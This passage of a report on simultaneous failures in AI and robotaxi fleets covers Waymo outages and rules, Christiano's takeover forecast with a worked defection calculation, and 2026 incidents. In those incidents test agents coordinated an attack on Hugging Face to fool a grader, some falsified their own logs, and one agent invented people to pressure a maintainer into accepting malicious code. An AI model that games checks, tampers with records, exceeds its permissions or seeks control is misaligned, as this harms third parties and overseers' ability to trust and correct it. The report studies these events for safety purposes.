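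This advantage depends on one car meeting the condition well before the rest do. Floods are often local, and in this case the company had time to respond. The power cut in San Francisco affected hundreds of cars on the same afternoon. Waymo still had a few hours between the first traffic lights going dark and the backlog of requests, but it had no automatic alert for a surge in requests.

Restricting the whole fleet is also easier than repairing it. The recall followed an incident in San Antonio. After a software update, Waymo had to pause its service in Atlanta when another car drove into a flooded street, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and at least two Waymo cars got stuck. Waymo had been tracking the storm and had already reduced the number of cars on the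 road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). It paused the service at around 11 a.m. In December, Koopman had wanted Waymo to withdraw cars like this, before they stopped, although the storm gave more warning than the substation fire had.

Construction zones caused a similar series of failures. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because their software could miss closed ramps and roadworks on freeways. In November three of its cars drove into a closed work area on a freeway south of San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state then barred the company from all California freeways, and that Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets. A software repair goes to every car, so any weakness it fails to fix remains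 across the whole fleet.

### California's rules for 2026

California regulates robotaxis through its Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission, and San Francisco has no power to regulate them itself. The state's rules for 2026 require operators to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also send an electronic message that marks an area as closed, and the operator must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The state law AB 1777 provides for these closures.

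The 53-minute call would clearly have violated the 30-second limit. If Waymo had answered each of the 31 calls within 30 seconds, dispatchers would have waited less than 16 minutes in total, instead of for most of the 2 hours and 36 minutes they were on the phone. They would have had more time for other emergencies on a day when the city received about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

Answering the phone faster would not necessarily have freed the ambulance. At 5:28 p.m., city staff asked Waymo to move the car, and 27 minutes later they were still asking when its crew would come. The ambulance needed a nearby crew or a car that could drive away by remote instruction.

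The two-minute limit might have helped the firefighters blocked by a Waymo car on Grant Avenue. At 5:32 and 5:37, the city had sent out messages to avoid the area, and the car was still blocking the avenue at 5:43. The new rule would have required Waymo to redirect its fleet by 5:34. The car could have turned away if it was still moving then, but if it was already waiting for an answer about a dark traffic light, an instruction to leave might not have helped unless it also told the car that it could cross.

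The rule would have been too slow at the substation. The fire department sent its crew at 2:18, and the Waymo car was already in the way when the crew arrived two minutes later.

Only about a fifth of the 42 incidents that day mentioned emergency services. Neither limit deals with a robotaxi that stops in front of a bus, and neither prevents a queue from forming. Officials could in theory have closed the whole dark area to robotaxis, effectively suspending the service there, but someone would have had to decide to do so before the cars got stuck.

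San Francisco has asked the state to go further by requiring operators to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, test them in joint exercises, and disclose where their cars stopped and for how long. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters they want additional permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. Cummings would also require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Waymo told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rule-making should address.

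## AI agents that misbehave together: a 2019 forecast and the events of 2026

The robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan stopped together, but the software was not pursuing a goal by stopping. *What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) described another way for AI systems to fail together, in which systems with goals of their own could behave well while that served those goals, then all stop behaving well at the same moment. The essay was a forecast and contained no experiments. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents joined in the same misconduct within a day, although under conditions very different from those Christiano had imagined.

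### Christiano's argument

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that improve its score. Suppose one version tries to do its task, while another tries to gain influence, such as money or control of an army. The second version also scores well, because developers would discard it if it scored badly. Developers therefore can't tell from the score which version they have.

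Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals and the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, and the system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable of seeking influence. On balance, he found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

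While people can still switch such a system off, it gains most by being useful and looking harmless. Tests may not expose it, since it benefits from passing them, and rewarding apparent honesty may only teach systems to seem honest. Developers could use other AI systems to search for the problem, but those are trained in the same way and may share it.

In Christiano's forecast, people hand over more work to automated systems until they could no longer recover if many failed at once. He expected people to understand this danger in general terms, but to find its size hard to estimate and precautions expensive. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he added that the systems would be fast and numerous and would have seen far more data about their own fields than any person. Even the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it might be automated.

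A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then makes recovery harder still, which can make it worthwhile for a system to try to take control. Suppose a system's influence is worth 10 to it if it keeps behaving well. If it tries to take control, it ends up with 100 if people cannot recover and nothing if they can. If the chance that people cannot recover is 2% in ordinary times, an attempt is worth 2 on average, so the system behaves well. If a war raises that chance to 20%, an attempt is worth 20, so the system tries to take control. Every other system with the same goals and the same estimate would change its behaviour at that point too, without any communication between them.

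The first failures make the crisis worse and push other systems further from the conditions they were trained for, so more of them fail. Frightened people make mistakes as well. The influence-seeking systems remain after the crisis, and people may no longer be able to remove them.

In the comments below his essay, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

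### Goals and ordinary malfunctions

Part of this story needs no goals at all. The hospital and electricity models of 2020 had none, and they still failed together.

Suppose 500 hospitals use the same AI purchasing agent, and after an earthquake every copy orders the wrong supplies. If this is a malfunction, the errors should give the agents no particular advantage and should stop when conditions return to normal, and the agents should not resist repair. If the agents were instead seeking influence, they would try to keep whatever control they had gained and might interfere with attempts to replace them.

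Christiano conceded that the two could look alike during the crisis. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to examine what the systems did afterwards or find records of their reasoning. Waymo's cars pass this test easily, since nearly all of them resumed driving on their own once they could.

### Would training produce such systems?

One commenter on the essay objected that real systems with the wrong goal do not pretend to have the right one. The example was a program that had learned to collect as many bonus items as possible in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. If seeming obedient were the best way to keep collecting, the program should have finished the race so that nobody would correct it, but it did not try to.

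The obvious reply is that the program knew nothing about the people judging it, but the commenter doubted that such knowledge would make a difference. The agents of July 2026 suggest that it can, because they knew they were being tested and many of them looked for ways to fool the test. However, they wanted a passing score on a task that someone had given them, which is quite different from a general desire for influence. Their behavior is closer to the other danger in Christiano's essay, in which AI systems become very good at raising whatever number people use to judge them.

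### Would different systems act at the same moment?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in the comments. He argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. He also pointed out that a coup by every world leader on the same day is not likely just because it is possible.

Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that systems might act if they expected people to take back their influence later. He also gave the example of China's warlord era, when one military commander after another seized power for himself without a strong agreement between them. Ngo answered that much depends on how powerful each system is. He thought coordinating against opposition would be difficult for systems as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

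It also matters whether the systems are copies. Suppose ten systems run a country's essential services, and an attempt to take control succeeds only if at least six take part. Success is worth 100 to each participant, failure is worth nothing, and staying out is worth 10. If a system thinks each of the other nine has an independent 20% chance of taking part, the chance that at least five do is about 2%. Taking part is therefore worth about 2 on average, so the system stays out. It would join only if it put the chance for each of the others at just over 30% or higher.

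If all ten systems run the same model and receive the same information, each can expect the others to reach the same conclusion, which removes most of this obstacle. A monoculture would therefore make Christiano's scenario easier even if the systems could not communicate.

### Sudden or gradual loss of control

The main rival view is that people would lose control without any decisive moment, and that this does not require AI systems to seek power or act together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests. For instance, a government that collects most of its revenue from automated companies can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on their income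 tax. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, as when companies use their new wealth to influence laws.

Christiano's essay also describes a gradual failure, in which companies, police forces and governments use AI to improve measures such as profit or the public's reported sense of security, while the things those measures were supposed to represent get worse. He thought people might never all agree that something had gone wrong. He treated the sudden failure as a possible later stage of the same process.

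Growing dependence therefore doesn't help decide between the two views, since both predict it. Suppose a power company has 50 staff who can run its network by hand, loses 4.5 of them a year, and needs 20 in an emergency. It drops below 20 after about seven years, with no visible effect at the time. On the gradual view, the loss has already occurred, while on the sudden view the shortage matters when the next crisis gives the automated systems a reason to stop obeying.

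The views differ more clearly about what the AI systems would do. If Christiano's sudden story is right, systems with good records would begin to ignore orders or seize resources once people could no longer stop them. Researchers might find signs of such intentions earlier, in the systems' reasoning or internal workings. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the systems could follow every order while people received a smaller share of income and could overturn fewer decisions each year. Finding no hidden intentions would be evidence against the sudden story but would do little to rule out the gradual one.

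### The agents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a program to attack and one flaw to use. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks had no legitimate solution because the flaw did not make the attack possible. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work. It started tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another.

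In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message on an improvised message board asking other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran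 GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attacking agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

### What the agents were after

The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

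Within hours of the first message, the agents had found a forbidden way to work out the correct answers. But they expected an automated checker to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents wanted Hugging Face's files mainly to learn how this checker worked, so that they could fool it.

OpenAI was not using such a checker, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks. The paper that describes ExploitGym had given them the idea that it was, and they passed this idea on to one another. Many agents held the same mistaken belief, much as language models in other studies gave the same wrong answers, and it led them to attack a company that had no part in the test.

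The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their reasons for joining, and most agents had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the checker, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or login details that agents could share | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
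| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail, so small differences mean little. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or login details come closest to Christiano's idea of seeking influence. They apparently wanted them in order to pass the test, and used them as soon as they could.

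Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the limits of their task, but this seldom stopped them. One gave its reasoning as "task impossible, peers doing it." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

The agents also showed little sign of planning to deceive people. At least a fifth of them showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of those records in experiments. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents aimed to mislead the automated checker. They often discussed how to get past automatic security checks but rarely wrote about hiding from people.

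This evidence has limits. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the research model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They found no hidden plan to act in a crisis, but their investigation was not designed to look for one.

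### Why about 500 agents did not join

Timing, rather than refusal, may explain why 500 of the agents that used the board did not join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, so at most 53 stayed out. Roughly 450 or more of the 500 must therefore come from the other 670 or so agents that used the board at some time that week.

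Wijk and colleagues published no breakdown of those agents. Some had small budgets and finished their runs on 9 July, two days before the attack began in earnest. Others may have arrived too late. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the eleven that had done most to coordinate the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the agents that remained.

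Decisions to hold back were reportedly rare. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another had access that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but did not do so because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen login details.

Nearly all the agents that were on the board when the attack began took part. The 700 participants were a small share of all the agents OpenAI had started (3.5% if there were 20,000, for example), but that may only be because few agents found the board.

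### Shared disposition, imitation and coordination

Agents can behave alike for different reasons. They may share a disposition, so that each responds to the same situation in the same way, even without contact. They may imitate one another. Or they may coordinate, adjusting their actions to one another and dividing up the work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* supports this distinction. It discusses collusion, its term for cooperation that people do not want, separately from correlated failures among similar agents and the spread of errors from one agent to the next.

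The board's mailboxes show how independent invention can lead to imitation. On the evening of 9 July an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later a different agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first. Both were copies of one model, and both were trying to get around an overcrowded list of messages. Later a third agent looked at such a folder, wrote that it would adopt the new convention, and made its own. From then on the practice also spread by imitation.

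| | How agents come to act alike | Example from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared disposition | Each responds in the same way to the same situation | Two agents invent mailboxes separately |
| Imitation | One sees what another does and copies it | Other agents adopt the mailboxes |
| Coordination | Agents assign tasks and wait for one another | One agent gives hundreds of assignments |

All three contributed to the attack. The agents already shared an interest in the checker. On 11 July one of them found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, and another repeated the method and posted the result. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files were about the attack. Only a quarter of the 100 agents in the table of motives had joined because they were assigned to.

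Coordination helped the agents do things that a single agent could not. One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Agents divided the work into areas and asked others to hold off while they used a shared tool. On 13 July, after one agent posted under another's name by mistake, they began to sign important messages cryptographically.

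Some agents even gave up their own chance of passing. An agent near the end of its budget would run an experiment that was likely to ruin its own task, then report the result to the rest. Other agents recruited these volunteers and sometimes pressured them. One recruiter told a hesitant volunteer that its score was already lost, but its experiment could save hundreds of others.

Coordination did not always make matters worse. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that the email would be an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

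Unlike the trading programs of 2007 and 2010, which could affect one another only through prices, these agents could explain their methods, persuade one another and hand over unfinished work, so a discovery by one could quickly change what hundreds did. A researcher could measure how much each process contributed by running the same agents first with no contact, then letting them see what others had done but not reply, and finally letting them talk freely. Researchers cannot separate these effects using the July records, because the agents that faced the same tasks also read the same board.

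### The UK institute's 122 runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a smaller case from the same month. AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge in a simulated network and ran it 122 times. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations.

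| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

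Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, which suggests that its copies shared a disposition to misbehave. The results are less informative about the other models. If all five had the same rate as GPT-5.6 Sol, one run in 35, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs.

The Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions arose from a single agent's sustained effort. The misconduct was spread over four days and affected 8% of the runs, so it was not a simultaneous failure.

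As in OpenAI's tests, difficult or impossible tasks seem to have encouraged the behaviour. Mistakes in AISI's instructions led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. But others broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve it properly, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the behaviour. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It planned to have METR review the incident independently.

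Both organisations had removed safeguards that ordinary users' agents would have, so neither case shows how often agents misbehave in everyday use. The cases also did not test the step on which Christiano's story of sudden failure depends, because nobody relied on these agents for anything essential, no crisis had given them a new opportunity, and people could still shut them down.

### The warnings before the attack

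Christiano thought society might not respond to such risks until it had a clear warning. He also worried that if people became good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one before a disaster. OpenAI had small failures first. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
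| 13 May | Other agents find such notes and begin to write their own |
| 26 May | Agents get unauthorised access to the internet; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a test of agents and let the test continue |
| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents puts a shared service out of action |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the service and shut it down |
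| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumes its tests |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise in early July how significant the messages between agents were. It accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

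The agents running the research model had also been trained while the earlier message board existed. If using the board helped them score well, training may have strengthened the habit. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators have shown that this happened. The mechanism would be the one in Christiano's first step, applied to a much more modest strategy than seeking power. One OpenAI researcher gave a simpler explanation, that the company had trained the agents to work with other agents in certain situations.

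On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot and said that it might be the last. This is her personal judgement, and the investigation does not establish how likely another warning is. The July agents were relatively easy to study because they wrote down their intentions. Agents that revealed less of their reasoning would leave investigators with weaker evidence.

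After 13 July, agents continued to compromise more of OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, and a later group rediscovered the message board and took over its system of signatures. OpenAI had closed the routes its staff knew about in early July, but agents found a new way to communicate within about a day of the tests restarting.

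## How fleets are designed, tested and monitored now

OpenAI meant to isolate the July 2026 agents from one another, but the agents found ways to leave messages through systems they shared. To find such links before its agents do, an operator has to start by listing everything that more than one agent uses.

### Listing what the units share

Nagaraj and Lee propose a fleet register that records how independently each agent acts, whether its actions can be undone, how much it can affect, and which model, prompts, tools and login details it uses. The model, prompts, tools and login details matter most for simultaneous failure. For example, two agents that do the same work with the same permissions are less likely to fail together if they run on different models.

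Here is part of a register for a hypothetical hospital group with 400 scheduling agents.

| Dependency | Agents that stop without it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 240 | Switch to model B |
| Model B | 160 | Switch to model A |
| Data centre that runs both models | 400 | None |
| Staff login service | 400 | Printed lists |
| Mobile network | 60 | Work offline for four hours |

The third row shows that having two nominally interchangeable suppliers does not help the hospitals if the data centre fails.

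*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, sorts the risks of simultaneous failure into single points of failure, outside triggers that hit separate users together, and harm from agents' interactions. It also mentions model retirement. If a supplier withdraws a popular model, many businesses have to switch on the same day, so a register also needs to include expiry dates. Nagaraj and Lee propose that the operator re-test the whole fleet whenever the shared model gets a new version.

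The outages of 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that shared parts can stop a fleet. The case for keeping a register of shared parts rests on argument alone. Cloudflare's engineers already knew about the feature file that stopped their network, because they had built it. Listing it in a register would have helped only if someone had also asked what a bad file would do.

### Fallbacks that don't need the failed part

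Suppose a service is down for ten hours a year, and its fallback works 90% of the time. Customers then lose one hour. But if four of the ten hours come from network failures that also disable the fallback, customers lose those four hours and a tenth of the other six, or 4.6 hours. Making the fallback more reliable during the other six hours would save at most 0.6 hours, because the remaining loss comes from the shared network.

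Incidents support independent fallbacks more strongly than any other design measure discussed here. In San Francisco, self-driving cars requested help from a person when they reached an unfamiliar junction, which failed when too many cars did so. At Cloudflare, security systems locked staff out of the tools they needed to make the repair.

The Bank of England is considering a fallback that would let one bank take over another's core functions, which its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, calls "enhanced recovery" (Seers, 2026). It would work only if the second bank did not depend on the same failed supplier and had the capacity to serve both banks' customers.

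*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes supervising agents that start other agents and give them work. If the operator shuts down only the supervisor, the others may keep running unseen. A stop command therefore has to be designed to reach every agent separately.

Checking an agent's work afterwards can't undo some actions, such as permanently deleting a hospital's records. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, the only ways to reduce harm from such actions are to remove agents' permission to take them or to limit how many agents have it. The proof assumes that a reviewer can't catch the action in time. If an operator delays every deletion by a day, that assumption no longer holds and review becomes useful again.

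### Limiting how far one fault can spread

Splitting a fleet into separate groups limits a fault that passes from agent to agent. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, where each affected agent passes the fault to two others on average, the fault reaches 80% of an undivided fleet. With four isolated groups, a fault that starts in one reaches 20% of the fleet, and with sixteen groups it reaches 5%.

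Agents that can talk to one another may undo this. Suppose each agent with a technical fault passes it to 0.8 others on average, so the fault dies out on its own. If each affected agent also persuades 0.4 others to take the harmful action, and the persuaded agents spread both the fault and the persuasion, each affected agent affects 1.2 others in total. The simulated outbreak then reaches 31% of the fleet. If the persuaded agents pass on only the persuasion, both chains die out. Nagaraj and Lee think that agents that write to shared files will usually pass on both.

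All of this is theoretical and the numbers are illustrative, although agents did get around their isolation in July 2026 by communicating. Separate groups also give no protection against a shock that reaches every group directly, such as a storm or a false news report.

### Reserves for the day every unit needs help

In a fleet of 1,000 independent units that each fail 1% of the time, 21 spares are enough in all but about one hour in a thousand. If the correlation between units is just 0.014, the operator needs about 85 spares, based on the beta-binomial calculation used in the earlier table of fleets. Splitting a fleet of independent units also increases the number of spares needed if they can't move between groups. Ten groups of 100 need about five spares each, or 50 in total.

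An operator can't keep enough spares to cover a day when all 1,000 units in a fleet stop, but it can reserve people and equipment for the most urgent cases, for example by training office staff to respond to cars' requests for help. It can also take some units out of service early so that fewer need help.

The reserve also has to be somewhere the shock doesn't reach. San Francisco's outage did not cut power to Waymo's remote assistants, who worked far away, but the crews who collected stranded cars had to drive through the same city. That evening showed the effects of a shortage of help, but not how large a reserve would have been enough.

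### When a second supplier is worth its cost

Adding a second supplier makes a fleet more diverse, but it also means a second set of software to maintain, test and teach, and failures affecting some part of the fleet will happen about twice as often. Recommendations for diversity often overlook these drawbacks.

Splitting a fleet between two suppliers may not reduce the expected loss. Suppose a single supplier fails once every five years and each stoppage costs €10 million, an average of €2 million a year. The operator then gives half the fleet to a second, equally reliable supplier. If losing half the fleet costs €5 million, each loss is half as large but losses happen twice as often, so the average is still €2 million a year.

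Using two suppliers is worthwhile when losing half the fleet is much less than half as bad as losing all of it. In a hospital, the working half might handle all the urgent patients, so a partial failure would cost only €1 million. The saving depends on how many of each supplier's failures also affect the other's systems.

| Share of failures that strike both suppliers | Average yearly loss | Saving from the second supplier |
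|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0.4 million | €1.6 million |
| 25% | €0.8 million | €1.2 million |
| 50% | €1.2 million | €0.8 million |
| 100% | €2.0 million | none |

If the second supplier costs an extra €1 million a year, it is worth having only when the shared part is below 37.5%.

The evidence on the shared part is experimental but indirect. Ross and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of their seven trading models. After removing each model's response to the gap between price and value, they found that pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. With only seven models, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, so this doesn't show that a second supplier is useless. The results do suggest that two of the best models from different companies may be poor backups for each other. Each buyer still has a reason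 to choose the best model available, even if all buyers together would be safer with more variety.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The failure came from one agent's mistake spreading to others rather than from a defect they all shared, so using models from different suppliers could have prevented it only if at least one model had been more sceptical.

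Adding a different kind of check may be more worthwhile than adding a different model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends adding human reviewers and fixed rules where possible. A rule that rejects any payment above €10,000 can't have the blind spots that Ghanem suspects models in the same family share, though it will also reject some legitimate payments.

### Giving the whole fleet the same shock

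Most tests give one unit one problem, so they can't show what happens when every unit has that problem at once. Effects such as queues, price movements and traffic jams appear only when many units are involved.

Ross and colleagues used their false commentary to test a whole simulated market in this way. Accurate information can also serve as the shock. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which red labels marked good news and green labels bad news, the reverse of the usual colours. The probabilities were unchanged and spelled out in full, but about a quarter of the language models' decisions became clear errors. If a widely used data service made such a change overnight, every agent that read it would encounter the change the next morning.

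*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes an inexpensive test for shared blind spots among agents that check one another. In its example, a company gives five fraud-detecting agents the same transactions, including types of fraud absent from their training data. If each agent independently misses 10% of new frauds, all five should miss the same one only once in 100,000. If all five miss the same 3% of new frauds, they share a blind spot. The guide also recommends moving from simulation to an isolated copy of the real system, then to a small pilot, and then to full use. It warns that a pilot can look better than full use because people watch it more closely.

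Central banks have begun to plan tests across whole markets. In an April 2026 letter, the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee, which had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, that it was using scenarios and simulations to study AI. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the work will look at whether trading agents sell together under stress. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reported that the Bank also considered building public goals into these agents' objectives. In June Breeden said that supervisors should stress-test disruptions that hit several firms at once, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks*.

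### Switching things off on purpose

A register lists only the dependencies that somebody remembered. Chaos engineering finds others by deliberately disabling part of a system and watching what else stops. Netflix pioneered it, and Amazon and Microsoft have adopted it, according to *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025). Engineers define normal service, for instance as completing 99% of orders within two seconds. They predict that service will stay normal during a particular fault, cause the fault, and fix any weakness that makes the prediction fail.

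The advantage of causing faults deliberately is that testers don't have to wait for them to happen. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by watching a live system.

Chaos engineering is new for language-model agents. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (May 2025) called its use on groups of agents "largely unexplored". *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026), which tests how agents cope when their tools fail, claimed to be the first to apply chaos engineering systematically to language-model agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that disturbs messages between agents, calls to the language model and calls to other tools. The tool records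 each disturbed run, but engineers had to compare it with an undisturbed one themselves, and the tool could not yet disturb the agents' memory.

These tools disrupt agents working on a task. Cutting off a thousand separate customers' agents at the same moment would also show how the agents behave when they all try to reconnect.

*LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* uses language-model agents to choose the faults, run the tests and improve the system being tested. Its case studies show that this is feasible on small and large systems. But if the same model also wrote the software, its tests may omit the faults it missed when writing the code.

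A live test can cause an outage. An operator can reduce that risk by starting with a few units at a quiet hour, as in a staged rollout, and by making sure a person can stop the test without using the service it has disabled.

### A blackout without mobile data

A power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights that robotaxis relied on. A longer one could also take away mobile data, because the batteries in phone masts run out. The following test is for a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robotaxis with 40 remote assistants, who can answer 80 requests a minute between them.

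The testers first run the scenario in simulation. At 6 p.m. on a weekday, the traffic lights go dark in a third of the city, where 300 of the cars are driving. Neither the cars nor the staff get any warning. Two hours later, the cars still in that area lose mobile data. While they are cut off, the fire service closes three streets and two ambulances cross the area. At 10 p.m. mobile data returns for all of them at once, but the lights stay dark until midnight.

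A car that loses its connection should finish its trip if it can and otherwise park. A car tested alone would nearly always find a space. If all 300 cars are still in the area at 8 p.m. and there are 200 free spaces within reach, at least 100 cars will have nowhere to park. The operator can pass the test only by getting most of the cars out of the area in the first two hours.

| Measurement | Pass mark |
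|---|---|
| Cars in the dark area when data fails | No more than the free parking spaces |
| Cars stopped in a traffic lane for over two minutes | Never more than five at once |
| Delay to either ambulance from a stopped car | Under one minute |
| Time to answer calls from emergency services | Under 30 seconds for every call |
| Passengers stuck in a stopped car | None for longer than 20 minutes |
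| Wait for an assistant after data returns | Under five minutes for every car |

The limit for answering calls is California's. The others are illustrative, and a real operator would have to agree on them with the city. The last limit tests recovery. If 200 parked cars each send one question when the connection returns, the assistants need two and a half minutes to answer them all. If each car resends its question every 30 seconds and the system treats every copy as new, the queue grows and the operator fails the test.

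The simulation should run many times with different traffic, and the operator should pass only if every run meets every requirement. After 59 successful runs, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 20 would fail. That confidence applies only to blackouts like those the simulator produces. If the simulator has too many parking spaces, for example, all 59 runs will share that error.

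A live rehearsal can check some of this. Testers can put 20 cars on real streets, switch off their data connections, and see whether they park as often as the simulator predicted. Dispatchers can phone the real hotline to ask for a car that can't be reached by radio to be moved, while other staff pose as 30 more callers. San Francisco has asked California to require joint exercises like these. The case for them is based on the telephone problems of December 2025, and no comparison of cities with and without rehearsals supports it yet.

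### Counting units in the same unusual state

Most monitoring tracks an average, which mainly reflects the easy cases that make up most of the work. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) argues that relying on this average gives false confidence in agents, and proposes sorting their failures by severity.

Suppose 1,000 customer-service agents answer 100,000 questions a day, and on a normal day between 1.8% and 2.2% of the answers are wrong. One day a supplier renames a field in its database, and 100 agents each give one wrong answer about a refund. The error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which looks like normal daily variation. But a count of agents reporting the same missing field would rise from zero to 100.

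Such a monitor needs a list of states to count, such as "waiting for a person", "using the fallback" or "cannot read a file". *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to test agents, suggests watching for changes in what agents remember or look up, in the tools they use, and in their surroundings or workload. The San Francisco power cut is a good reason for Waymo's new alert, but the alert covers only the state that had already caused trouble.

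Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous answers as suspicious when the question is unfamiliar or ambiguous. The same rule would be useless on ordinary questions, because capable models mostly agree when they are right. An operator could send a case to a person only when it looks unlike the training data and every model still gives the same confident answer.

### Estimating correlation from daily failures

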